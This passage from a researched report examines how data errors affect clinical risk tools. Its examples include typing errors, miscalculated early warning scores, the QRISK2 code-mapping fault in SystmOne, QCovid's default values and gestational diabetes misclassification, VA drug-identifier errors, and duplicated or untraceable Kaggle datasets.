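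HuffPost UK's *People Are Being Offered Jabs* describes two similar cases. A woman who is five foot seven was invited for a flu vaccine because her record gave her height as 57 cm. The nurse opened the record and did not give the injection. Another woman had a recorded BMI of 77, which her doctor attributed to a typing error. He encouraged her to have the Covid-19 vaccine anyway.

In Thorp's case and, on the expert's account, in Reid's, a rule rather than a machine-learning model grouped the patient by comparing the recorded BMI with a cut-off. A machine-learning model would also have accepted the same number from the same field without warning. The operators of QCovid, which is a fitted formula, added a check that capped BMI at 47, but this would not have helped Thorp if the formula had used his entry. The cap would have replaced an absurd BMI with a believable one that still counted as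 severe obesity. Errors are also easier to trace in a rule. Thorp's surgery took only a day to find the field responsible once he asked, whereas a model that combines dozens of weighted inputs may have no single field to check.

These cases establish that a single typing error at a surgery can pass uncorrected into a decision about treatment, and Reid's shows that the result can be fatal. They cannot show how often this happens, and they are a biased sample, because people notice an unexpected offer but seldom notice one that never arrives. In *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care*, Jukaku and Lamba (2025) describe running group clinics at a London surgery for patients with a BMI over 35. Several people on the list were of normal weight but had an old typing error in their records. Jukaku and Lamba thought it likely that other patients had missed an invitation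 because their records gave a falsely normal BMI, and those patients would have had no reason to ring the surgery.

### How often staff mistype a result

In *Measuring the rate of manual transcription error in outpatient point-of-care testing*, Mays and Mathias (2019) counted typing errors by comparing 6,930 typed blood glucose results with the values the meters had sent. Meters in 60 American clinics sent results to the record automatically, but without the name of the doctor who had ordered the test, so staff typed the same results in again for billing.

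Mays and Mathias found that staff had typed 260 glucose readings (3.7%) wrongly. Of these, 37 contained characters that were not numbers, which the software accepted. Another 37 (0.5% of all entries) were wrong by more than 20%, typically because of a dropped, added or swapped digit. Jukaku and Lamba call this second group potentially dangerous, which is a little strong because it includes errors that the standard grid for judging glucose readings rates as unlikely to cause harm. Mays and Mathias read the notes of all 74 patients in the two groups and found no harm that they could attribute to the errors, but in five cases the doctor had copied the wrong figure into the notes. Only one doctor noticed a mistake, a reading of 13 mg/dL instead of 132 in a patient who seemed well. The correct result was also on screen in every case, so the study probably understates the danger in clinics that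 have only the typed result.

*Lost in Transcription* (Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues, 2026) compared glucose readings that nurses at the Royal Melbourne Hospital copied onto paper charts in 2019 with the same readings sent directly from the meters to software that nobody used for treatment. Of 4,391 readings, 7.4% were missing from the chart and 13% were recorded incorrectly. About half of the incorrect values (6.9% of all readings) were off by at least 0.4 mmol/L, enough to matter in a patient whose glucose is near the lower limit. The recorded time was off by more than five minutes in 36% of cases. The paper suggests that charts were often with another team, so nurses filled them in later from memory or notes.

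In the same study, nurses left out 41% of results for ketones, which the body produces when it lacks insulin, and all the omitted results were normal. The gaps were therefore not random, and a tool that filled them with the average of the recorded values would overstate the missing results.

Error rates this low can still affect many patients because records are long. If 0.5% of entries are badly wrong and the errors are independent, a patient with 100 entries has about a 40% chance of having at least one such error. Most do no lasting damage to a risk score, because a tool that uses the latest reading stops using the wrong value once staff take a new reading. The dangerous errors are in measurements that staff rarely take. Reid's record apparently contained no later BMI, so the figure from 2004 was still the latest in 2021.

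### Wrong totals and guessed breathing rates

Hospitals use early warning scores to notice patients who are getting worse. Staff give each vital sign points according to how abnormal it is, add them up and call for help above a threshold. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, recalculated the scores for 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on one surgical ward in Oxford, where nurses did the arithmetic by hand. Among the complete sets, 16.9% contained a scoring error. Of the 1,554 sets that should have triggered an alert, staff recorded too low a score in 515 (33.1%). Errors were most common when the score was most useful. Nurses wrongly scored 55.3% of the first nonzero sets after a run of zeros, compared with 3.0% of sets within the run.

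*Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review, cites a study in which staff miscalculated the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) for 18.9% of patients. It also cites a simulation in which only 11% of trained nurses correctly calculated the related Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS).

Some of the Oxford mistakes may have reflected clinical judgement. When staff wrongly recorded no alert, the next set of observations was below the alert threshold 73.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% after a correct alert. Clifton and colleagues infer that nurses were using information that the score leaves out, such as how the patient looked. Another possible explanation is that a one-point error changes the alert only if the true score is close to the threshold, and patients close to the threshold are the most likely to drop back below it on their own. Either way, software that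 adds up the points removes the arithmetic errors, but it still relies on the vital signs that staff enter.

Breathing rate is the least reliable of those inputs, because staff usually count it by eye. If they counted accurately, the rates of a large group of patients should form a smooth bell curve. *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?* applied this test to electronic records from 2009 and 2010 at six hospitals. The recorded rates clustered at 18 and 20, and the researchers concluded that staff entered these values as shorthand for "normal". Rates varied no more on the day before a transfer to intensive care than on admission, even in patients whose lungs were failing.

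*Improving respiratory rate accuracy* (2019) compared the respiratory rates recorded on one American ward with a reference count. Before the ward put timers on the equipment trolleys and retrained staff, 36% of recorded rates were within two breaths of the reference. Afterwards, 58% were, and the median recorded rate fell from 18 to 14 breaths per minute. For a risk tool fitted to the earlier records, this fall would be dataset shift, even if the patients had not changed.

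The habit also occurs outside American wards. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* covers health centres in Rwanda where staff enter children's vital signs into decision-support software. Staff at four of the centres repeatedly entered the same breathing rate. In *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children*, about 79% of the children's breathing rates recorded in Kenyan hospitals ended in an even digit. That alone is weaker evidence of guessing, because anyone who counts breaths for half a minute and doubles the result always gets an even number.

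What a miscount does to a score depends on where the cut-offs are. Latten, Spek and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*, showed 448 Dutch doctors, nurses and students five videos of a healthy volunteer breathing at a fixed rate. They then worked out how many points each person's count would have produced on four scores for detecting critical illness:

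| Score | Wrong points for breathing rate | Too few | Too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS | 8.8% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| qSOFA | 8.9% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| NEWS | 18.2% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| MEWS | 37.1% | 5.0% | 32.2% |

All four rows use the same counts. MEWS did worst largely because of one video, in which the volunteer took 28 breaths a minute. MEWS gives an extra point at 30 or more, and 72% of participants counted at least 30. The ranking might have been different with other breathing rates, so the table is weak evidence that MEWS is the least reliable score.

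### Prescriptions for a dog on the owner's record

An accurate value can be attached to the wrong person. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn (her middle name), a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan who went into hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. On the fourth day a member of staff, referring to high scores in her chart, told her that she would get no more opioids, and the hospital discharged her. Two weeks later her gynaecologist wrote to end her care, citing a NarxCare report.

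NarxCare is software that summarises a patient's history in the state registries of controlled drugs, such as opioids and sedatives, and gives an overdose risk score from 000 to 999. In one case, a woman named Kathryn owned two sick rescue dogs, and vets had prescribed them opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, some at doses that would be very high for a person. Prescriptions for pets are recorded under the owner's name, so her NarxCare record apparently looked like that of a patient who was collecting drugs from several doctors.

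WIRED reported only that the dogs' prescriptions "apparently" raised Kathryn's score. Her score might have been high without them, because she was also prescribed a benzodiazepine alongside her opioids, a combination known to raise the risk of overdose. She could not check by recalculating the score without the dogs' prescriptions, because the formula was proprietary. When the same reporter returned to the case in The New York Times' *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score* (2024), the reporter still wrote that the score "seems to have been elevated" by the dogs' prescriptions.

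Appriss, the vendor at the time, told WIRED that it was "very rare" for pets' prescriptions to drive up a score, but gave no figure. *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the present vendor, Bamboo Health, describes the overdose score as the output of a logistic regression with ten inputs, all from the state registries. About 90% of patients score below 400. The score compares a patient's prescriptions with those of people who died of an accidental overdose, and Bamboo Health says it does not predict whether the patient will have one. The company also says that clinicians should never refuse a drug because of the score alone, and that patients who find a mistake should ask the state's registry administrator to correct it.

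If the score uses only registry data, a misfiled prescription directly affects it, and nothing else about the patient can offset the error. Bamboo Health's advice on use is sensible, but Kathryn's gynaecologist cited the report as the reason for dropping her, so her treatment depended on how doctors interpreted the report as well as on what it contained. She was still trying to clear her record when WIRED published the story.

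A score can mislead even when the data are correct. Both articles cite research in which about 20% of the people flagged as "doctor shoppers" by similar criteria had cancer and were properly seeing several specialists. Their records were accurate, so removing dogs' prescriptions from the registry would not help them.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity that collects reports of drug errors, described a mix-up in *Barking up the wrong profile* (October 2020). Staff at a hospital clinic were checking a woman's medicines against a list from an outside prescription network. The list included enalapril, a blood pressure drug. She told them the drug was for her dog, and the pharmacy confirmed this. That pharmacy created pet profiles with the owner's surname and date of birth, so a pharmacist may have picked the wrong one of two nearly identical entries, though nobody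 established this. Other pharmacies that the institute contacted used the animal's own birth date or an invented one.

The woman could correct the list because she was awake and knew her medicines. The institute worried about patients who are confused on admission, and about insulin, sedatives and epilepsy drugs, which vets also prescribe. The effect on a risk tool would depend on how it uses prescriptions. QRISK2 also requires a coded diagnosis, so a stray enalapril prescription alone would not raise a score, but a tool that inferred the diagnosis from the prescription would count a condition the patient did not have.

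Neither case shows how many records contain another patient's data, or how many people have their history split between two records. The QRISK3 data have high rates of valid NHS numbers, but a valid number can still be on the wrong person's record. For one step in the process, Mays and Mathias cite an estimate that barcode scanners read a wrong code at least once in 84,000 scans, and they add that staff can also scan a stray label belonging to another patient. Hazara and colleagues recommend sending meter readings to the record automatically, but they give a similar warning about identifying the patient at the device. Automatic transfer would have prevented the typing errors in their study, but it cannot stop a reading from going to the wrong patient's record. A range check would usually miss such a reading because the value itself is plausible.

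## Official investigations: code mapping and default values in QRISK2 and QCovid

A mistake in a tool's code mapping or a badly chosen default value affects every patient whose record contains that code or lacks that value, whereas a typing error usually affects one patient. Public bodies in England and the United States have documented large faults of this kind, with dates and numbers that the case reports lack.

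### QRISK2 in SystmOne

QRISK2 estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke from numbers such as age, blood pressure, height and weight, and from whether the patient has conditions such as diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and chronic kidney disease. SystmOne, the records system that TPP supplied to about 2,600 practices, had a built-in QRISK2 calculator. When a doctor opened the calculator, the software filled in the form from the patient's record. A practice could also use the scores to search all its records for high-risk patients, without anyone opening the individual forms.

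The yes-or-no answers depended on code mapping. QRISK2 used British clinical codes called Read 2, while SystmOne stored CTV3 codes, so one set had to be translated into the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes were already missing from the tool before it went into SystmOne, and that mistakes in translating Read 2 to CTV3 made the problem worse. It is not clear from TPP's account who left out the codes.

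Such mistakes can make a score too low by omitting an illness the patient has, or too high by adding one the patient does not have. The MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that the fault could have produced errors in both directions (MHRA, 2016). The official statements do not list the conditions involved, so outsiders cannot work out how large a typical error was.

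*In full*, a June 2016 letter to practices from Geddes, NHS England's head of primary care commissioning, explained which scores were safe. The mapping transferred data from the patient's record to the form, so the score was right if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details and history. The online calculator was also unaffected because it never read the record. Scores that SystmOne had calculated from the record since 2009 might be wrong.

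### How the fault came to light

NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) dates TPP's discovery of the errors to April 2016, but Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* quotes GP leaders who said pop-up messages had already warned of possible inaccuracy for some months. Practices learned the size of the problem on 29 April, when they received lists of patients to check. As Pulse had reported, those lists went back only to October 2015, although TPP said some of the errors dated from 2009.

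The calculator kept running for about two more weeks, until MHRA told TPP to disable it. MHRA also said it would look into whether the tool should have stayed active for so long after the first problems appeared. None of the official accounts explains what made TPP suspect the mapping.

While the tool was off, TPP sent doctors to the online version. This avoided the mapping fault but brought back the risk of typing errors. Ardens, which supplies templates for practice software, warns of this risk in its advice on the online QRISK3 calculator. By 9 June TPP had written new mappings with the help of MHRA and HSCIC, the health service's data body (later NHS Digital). According to Pulse, TPP said the repaired tool had also passed an external validation.

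TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each practice. The estimate covers records that needed review, and the number of wrong scores may have been much larger. Grant Ingrams, deputy chair of the GPs' IT subcommittee, told Pulse that the fault affected everyone who had had a QRISK score.

### The recall

NHS England asked practices to review four groups of patients. TPP recalculated every score with the corrected tool, and practices compared the result with the score in the record:

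| Priority | Treatment at the time of review | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or the patient has a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | On a statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or more |

There are two cut-offs because NICE lowered the risk at which it recommended considering statins from 20% to 10% in 2014. The 20% level still applied to drugs for mildly raised blood pressure.

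The third group was the hardest to advise. Statins lower cholesterol, which is an input to QRISK2, so a score of 8% in someone taking a statin may mean that the person was always at low risk or that the drug has lowered their score. The letter suggested telling these patients that nobody knew their untreated score. They could then stay on the drug, or stop and have their risk checked every year.

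Patients who moved from a SystmOne practice to one with other software could take the wrong score with them, so HSCIC traced these patients and sent their new doctors both the wrong and the corrected scores. TPP also agreed to fund a payment to practices of £6.50 per affected patient, or about £1.7 million if practices claimed for 260,000 people. The deadline for starting any new treatment was 31 October 2017, about 16 months after the repair.

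### What is known of harm

MHRA judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low, and NHS England said that in tests the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. The average is of little use here because a mapping fault can change a few patients' scores by a large amount and leave the rest unchanged, as the hidden-diabetes example showed. NHS England itself identified scores that had crossed a treatment threshold as the main danger.

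The recall lists are also a poor basis for counting harm. The new scores used current data, so a patient who correctly scored 9% in 2010 might score 12% in 2016 from being six years older, and would then be on the list. The lists could also miss the patients whom the fault had harmed most. Someone who was wrongly scored at 8%, had a heart attack in 2013 and then started a statin would fit none of the three statin groups, and people who had died would not be listed. The recall was designed to find people who could still benefit, which was the sensible priority.

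Ingrams pointed out that the error could have harmed patients either through a stroke that a statin might have prevented or through side effects of a statin they did not need. Neither would be easy to trace to the software, because statins prevent only some heart attacks and strokes, and no doctor could tell which ones a correct score would have prevented. The official documents from 2016 and 2017 contain no count of heart attacks, strokes or side effects due to the error, so the extent of any harm is unknown.

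### The formula was sound

The QRISK2 formula did not cause the problem in SystmOne. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues list validations of the formula by several teams, using British practice databases, clinical cohorts and patients in other countries. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compared QRISK2's predictions with risks estimated from another large British database. On average, the two were similar in people under 65, and QRISK2's predictions were 2.2 percentage points too high in older people. The differences were larger in some groups, including people with diabetes, but these are ordinary errors of prediction unrelated to SystmOne.

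The validation studies could not have found the fault, because they never used SystmOne's code table. Comparing the scores in patients' records with recalculated ones might have raised suspicion, but a mapping error would be hard to distinguish from other causes of disagreement. *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing* made this comparison for English patients, found imperfect agreement and gave four possible reasons: the study used QRISK3 where doctors had used QRISK2, it filled in missing data differently, its code lists might differ from those in practice software, and patients' data might have changed since the doctor calculated the score.

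### QCovid: the validation

QCovid estimates the risk of catching Covid-19 and then dying or going into hospital. Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020), in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, built it from the records of 6.08 million adults at English practices and tested it on 2.17 million at other practices. For deaths among men, the C statistic was 0.928. This statistic is the equivalent of AUROC for events over time, and measures how often people with higher scores die sooner. Results for women were similar, and calibration was good. The 5% of people with the highest scores accounted for 75.7% of the deaths over 97 days.

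The Office for National Statistics then tested the formula independently. *Validating the QCOVID risk prediction algorithm for risk of mortality from COVID-19*, a follow-up study in Wales, reports that this test covered 35 million adults. In *An external validation of the QCovid risk prediction algorithm*, Nafilyan, Humberstone and colleagues (2021) reported high discrimination for men and women in both waves of data. The tool was very well validated by the usual standards.

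Even so, most people with high scores did not die of Covid-19. The validation sample had 1,722 deaths in the first period, so about 1,300 of the roughly 108,000 people in the top 5% died, or 12 in every 1,000. If a data fault wrongly added a healthy person to such a group, that person's survival would look no different from that of most others in the group.

### QCovid on national records

In February 2021 NHS Digital ran QCovid on seven national datasets to find more people for England's Shielded Patient List. The list covered those whom officials considered most vulnerable, who were advised to stay at home and strictly avoid contact with others. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives two thresholds for adding someone, an absolute risk of 0.5% of catching and dying of Covid-19 and a relative risk of 10, meaning ten times the risk of a person of the same age and sex with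 no other risk factors. The run left out people under 19 or over 100, and anyone whom a clinician had already assessed as being at low or medium risk.

This added 1.7 million people to the list. Merrifield reports in the Pulse article *Data lowdown* that 820,000 of them also moved up the queue for vaccination.

In development, Clift's team had filled gaps in BMI, ethnicity, deprivation and smoking by multiple imputation. The national run used fixed default values instead:

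| Missing item | Value assumed in the national run | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 31 | Counts as obese |
| Ethnicity | The group with the highest risk, Black African | Overstates risk for everyone else |
| Sex | The sex with the higher risk, male | Overstates risk for women |
| Postcode | Average deprivation | Too high for some, too low for others |

Pulse's *Additional people are now being added to the Shielded Patient List*, a guide for GPs, specified the assumed ethnicity and sex. NHS Digital described 31 as the midpoint BMI in its data. This is halfway between 15 and 47, the lowest and highest values the run accepted, so it may be the middle of that range rather than a typical person's BMI.

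Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data* reports NHS Digital's figure of about 430,000 people with at least one default value. NHS Digital accepted that this might overstate some people's risk, but thought it "highly unlikely" that a single default would put anyone on the list. That is plausible, because a default multiplies the person's existing risk. If the assumed ethnicity doubled a woman's risk and the assumed BMI raised it by another 30%, her calculated relative risk would be 2.6 times too high. If her true relative risk was 1, she would stay far below the threshold of 10, but if it was 4 because of some other illness, she would score 10.4 and receive a letter. The figure of 430,000 is therefore an upper limit on the number of people defaults could have wrongly added, and the true number is probably much lower. NHS Digital did not say how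 many people would have stayed off the list if their records had been complete.

The published validation does not cover these 430,000 people because it tested the formula with carefully imputed values. The earlier simulations by Tsvetanova's team showed that changing how missing values are filled in can harm calibration. In this case, the direction of the error was at least known in advance, and GPs could see in the record whether a default had been applied.

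NHS Digital, which ran the tool, first told Pulse that a missing postcode led to the highest deprivation score, then that it led to the average, so Pulse had to correct its report. Missing postcodes were therefore an exception to the precautionary rule.

### Gestational diabetes read as diabetes

Unlike the default values, which were chosen, the other QCovid fault was a mistake in which the tool counted some women's past gestational diabetes as current diabetes. Gestational diabetes develops in pregnancy and usually goes away after the birth. Within days of the first letters, young, healthy women were ringing their surgeries to ask why they should shield, and GPs alerted the health service. Pulse reported that NHS Digital acknowledged the problem that weekend. Some women had rightly received letters, because past gestational diabetes raises the risk of type 2 diabetes and can matter in combination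 with other factors.

The likely cause is again code mapping. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* (2021), the published code list, explains that the national run used more codes than the researchers had used to develop the model, in order to miss fewer people at risk. The diabetes list, which the Phenotype Library's *diabetes* (2026) reproduces, includes a code for maternal diabetes that complicates childbirth. A woman could still have that code in her record years after her blood sugar returned to normal. This is consistent with the fault but does not prove that the code caused it, and NHS Digital did not name a specific code.

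The relative threshold probably made the problem worse for younger women. A healthy woman of 30 has a tiny absolute risk of dying of Covid-19, and her estimated risk would stay tiny even with a wrongly recorded diagnosis. But that diagnosis could multiply her estimated risk relative to other women of 30, and the tool also added people because of their relative risk.

NHS Digital later said that a woman could leave the list if gestational diabetes was her only significant condition, her BMI was between 16 and 41, and a blood sugar test taken since the birth and within the past year showed no diabetes. Women who left the list would still get their vaccine early.

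Officials had foreseen this kind of error. DHSC and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm*, a government transparency record, quotes a hazard log that named poor coding in GP and hospital records as a reason why the tool might wrongly class someone as high risk. The record also states that preventive measures had stopped the hazardous scenarios from occurring. That is hard to reconcile with the letters to these women, unless the statement covers only the separate calculator that clinicians fill in by hand.

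### Was it right to overestimate?

NHS Digital defended the defaults as a deliberate precaution. If the tool had assumed average values, some people at high risk with incomplete records would have received neither a letter nor an early vaccine, and might have died. Someone wrongly included could ask a GP to take them off the list, and shielding was only advice. Partha Kar, NHS England's adviser on diabetes, made a similar point about the gestational diabetes error, calling it good news that the tool had overestimated risk rather than underestimated it.

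There were harms, though. *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown*, a National Audit Office review of shielding in 2020, cites a survey in which 94% said they were following the shielding advice mostly or completely. The review could not establish whether shielding had reduced deaths. GPs told Pulse that they spent long hours on patients' questions and that people with inaccurate letters were anxious. Vaccine was scarce, so each person who moved up the queue delayed somebody else. Alexander Reid's death showed that an early place in the queue carried some risk for a young adult.

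People could be removed from the list, but this may have been rare at first. *Number of people added by QCOVID by week*, an unsigned analysis, found that over 1.5 million people had joined through QCovid by 22 February and that the number had hardly changed by the end of March. Perhaps most letters were justified, people who doubted theirs did not ask for a review, or GPs had no time to do one.

The argument for precaution is strong for vaccination, where a mistake usually meant that a healthy person got a dose some weeks early. It is weaker for shielding, which asked people to give up most contact with others for a benefit nobody had measured. Both depended on the same list, but NHS Digital could have used the cautious defaults to set vaccine priority and asked people with missing data to confirm their weight and ethnicity before advising them to stay at home. That would have taken time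 and staff during a wave of infections, and NHS Digital said it added people directly to act fast and spare GPs work. Given what officials knew in February 2021, the defaults were defensible, unlike the misread diagnosis, which protected hardly anyone.

How cautious a default value should be also depends on the tool's purpose. QRISK2 fills in an expected value for a missing cholesterol result because it is meant to inform a discussion about lifelong treatment. Worst-case values would lead to statin recommendations for many healthy people just because they were missing a blood test.

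### Wrong drug identifiers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics, began replacing its records system in October 2020 with one from Cerner, now Oracle Health. Because patients can use any VA hospital, the old and new systems had to share data. Each drug has an identifying number, which the new system sends to a central database. When a doctor at a hospital with the old system orders a drug, the software uses those numbers to warn of allergies, duplicates and dangerous combinations.

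This decision support software compares lists and issues warnings but does not estimate probabilities. The case belongs here because the fault, like the one in QRISK2, was a wrong translation of codes between two systems.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) traced the fault to an error in Oracle Health's software, which attached wrong identifiers to prescriptions processed by the VA's mail-order pharmacy. Patients received the right drugs, but the central database held the wrong identifiers. On 31 March 2023, staff at a hospital with the old system saw a warning that did not fit the patient's drugs. Oracle Health corrected the software a week later but left the wrong identifiers already in the database, assuming that the old prescriptions would expire within a year. Those identifiers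 were attached to prescriptions for about 120,000 patients, some 67,000 of whom had also received prescriptions at hospitals with the old system.

The search for the cause uncovered further errors, including missing and duplicated prescription and allergy records. The VA could not tell which patients these errors had affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or allergy recorded in the new system as at risk, about 250,000 people. That figure is the number of people who may have been exposed to the errors, not the number of failed checks or injuries.

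In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2024) told Congress about a patient who was harmed. The patient had adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of certain essential hormones, and depended on prednisone, a steroid. A doctor at a hospital with the new system had prescribed it, but the prescription was not visible in the old system at the centre where the patient went for rehabilitation. A pharmacist and a nurse practitioner each reviewed the patient's medicines without noticing that prednisone was missing. On the fifth day without the drug, the patient began to behave oddly, eventually found the prescription on a mobile phone and had to go to an emergency room. The error was a missing prescription rather than a wrong identifier, and the staff who checked the medicines relied on the same incomplete list as the software.

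Until the data were corrected, the VA asked staff at hospitals on the old system to do the safety checks by hand, which took several steps for each new prescription. The inspectors doubted that staff could keep this up. In February 2025 the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to correct the data, and in May 2025 it closed its recommendation to review patients for harm.

### What revealed each fault

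| Fault | Began | Noticed | Time undetected | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 code mapping | 2009 | By April 2016 | About seven years | TPP identified it; the prompt is not public |
| QCovid, gestational diabetes | February 2021 | February 2021 | Days | Healthy women questioned their letters |
| VA drug identifiers | October 2020 | March 2023 | 29 months | Hospital staff saw a warning that made no sense |

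Errors seem to have been found faster when someone who could recognise them saw the output. With QCovid, hundreds of thousands of letters went out in one week, and a woman who has never had diabetes outside pregnancy knows that a letter calling her extremely vulnerable is odd. A QRISK2 score of 9% looks normal to both doctor and patient, even when it should be 12%. The VA fault was in between, because staff can recognise a warning about the wrong drug but have nothing to alert them when a warning fails to appear.

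The fault in QCovid was found quickly partly because of the precaution, since errors that added people to the list led to complaints. If the code list had instead missed people with diabetes, they would have received no letter, and the fault might have lasted much longer.

Routine data checks did not find the fault in either of the two cases where it is known what prompted the discovery. A simple check could have found the QRISK2 fault. A tester could create a made-up patient for each relevant code, let SystmOne fill in the form, type the same history in by hand and compare the two scores. The VA's plan came close to such a test. According to the inspectors, it covered the transfer of data from the new system to the central database, but nobody verified what a doctor at a hospital with the old system would see.

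## Audits of development data: duplicates, untraceable datasets and codes added after discharge

The faults in SystmOne, the national QCovid run and the VA's records arose when organisations put software into service. The data that developers use to build and test a tool can also be faulty. Validation still predicts the tool's performance fairly if the live data have the same fault, as the hidden-diabetes example showed, but it is too optimistic if the fault is only in the training and test data. Researchers can often find such a fault by auditing a published dataset or paper, without access to any hospital.

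### Copies of test patients in the training data

Internal validation tests a model on records that the developers held back. If a copy of one of those records is also in the training data, the model can get it right by recalling the copy. Recall is no help in a hospital, where the patients are new to the model. (Duplicates in a live record system do a different kind of damage, because they distort a patient's score rather than the test.)

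Suppose a research group has 1,000 chest X-ray files but only 800 different images, because 200 of them appear twice. The group trains a model on 800 files chosen at random and tests it on the other 200. About 64 of the test files will have a copy in the training data. If the model has memorized every training image and its diagnosis, it gets those 64 right. If it is right 70% of the time on images it has never seen, it also gets about 95 of the other 136 right. The group reports an accuracy of 80%, but the model would be right for 70% of new patients.

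The same calculation with other numbers of copies gives these results:

| Collection | Test files with a copy in training | Measured accuracy if the true figure is 50% | Measured accuracy if the true figure is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image once | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| A quarter of the images twice | 32% | 66% | 80% |
| Every image twice | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Every image five times | 99.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

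If half the patients are ill, a model with a true accuracy of 50% does no better than a coin toss, yet it would look almost perfect if the data contained five copies of each image. Five exact copies are unusual, but several near-identical slices from one patient's CT scan could have a similar effect.

These figures are a worst case because they assume the model remembers its training records perfectly. A large neural network can come close to that, but a formula with ten weights cannot memorise individual patients, so duplicates inflate its results much less. Duplicates still make the sample look larger than it is. The remedy is to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split between training and test data, but this requires knowing which records belong to the same patient, and that information is often lost when people anonymise and merge datasets.

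Merged datasets were a serious problem in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from 2020, of which 62 passed quality screening, and judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use. They used the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and published under a new name. A developer who combines two of these may not know that one already contains the other. The developer can then train and test on the same images while believing that they came from different hospitals, in which case the supposed external validation doesn't test the model on independent data.

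Roberts and colleagues also found that a commonly used comparison group consisted of X-rays of children aged one to five. A model that compares these with X-rays of adults who have Covid-19 can score well by telling children from adults. The researchers identified such weaknesses but did not measure how much they improved the results in each of the 62 papers.

Copying continued after the pandemic. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*, by the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026), traces a set of 2,940 photographs of children. A retired engineer collected them from the internet, labelled half of them as showing autistic children and uploaded the set to the data-sharing website Kaggle in 2019. Kaggle eventually took it down, but the engineer reposted it elsewhere and other users uploaded their own versions, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. Merging two versions would have included many of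 the children twice. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, reports that over 90 published papers used the photographs. Removing the duplicates would not have made the data usable, because nobody had confirmed the children's diagnoses.

### Two tables of unknown origin

Data provenance is the record of who collected a dataset, when, where, how and from whom. Without it, a developer cannot tell whether the people in the data resemble the patients the tool will be used on, or even whether they are real.

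While looking for research data, Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology, noticed that many datasets on Kaggle had no stated source. Kaggle belongs to Google and hosts over 550,000 datasets. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) audited two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Each has one row per supposed patient. The stroke dataset has 5,110 rows and 12 columns, including average blood glucose, body mass index and smoking status.

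The team checked each table's description against nine items about where the data came from in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist for prediction models. According to QUT (2026), the tables met none of them. The descriptions do not include when, where, why or how the data were collected.

A score of 0 out of 9 reflects how the data are described, so a hospital that uploaded genuine records without explanation would get the same score. What Gibson's team found inside the tables is stronger evidence against them. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real records have many gaps, as the QRISK3 development data did.

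Each oddity could have an innocent explanation, but nobody can check because nobody knows who collected the data. Whoever uploaded the tables may have deleted incomplete rows, and two real people can have identical rows if a table has few columns and rounded values. If the identical rows are true copies, they inflate the measured performance of any model tested on a random split of the table.

In February 2026 the team's preprint described the data as "likely to be simulated or fabricated", as quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). The abstract of the journal version, published in June, concludes only that the authenticity of the tables could not be verified. This is enough to rule the tables out for medical use, because a developer who cannot show that the patients existed has no grounds for applying the results to other patients.

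Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that built clinical prediction models on one of the two tables. Their first authors worked in 32 countries. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Most studies had no ethics statement.

### How far the models reached patients

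The team found evidence of clinical use for three of the models. Retraction Watch describes three papers that appear to be about these models. One paper's authors wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, another's claimed that their model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and the third's said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic.

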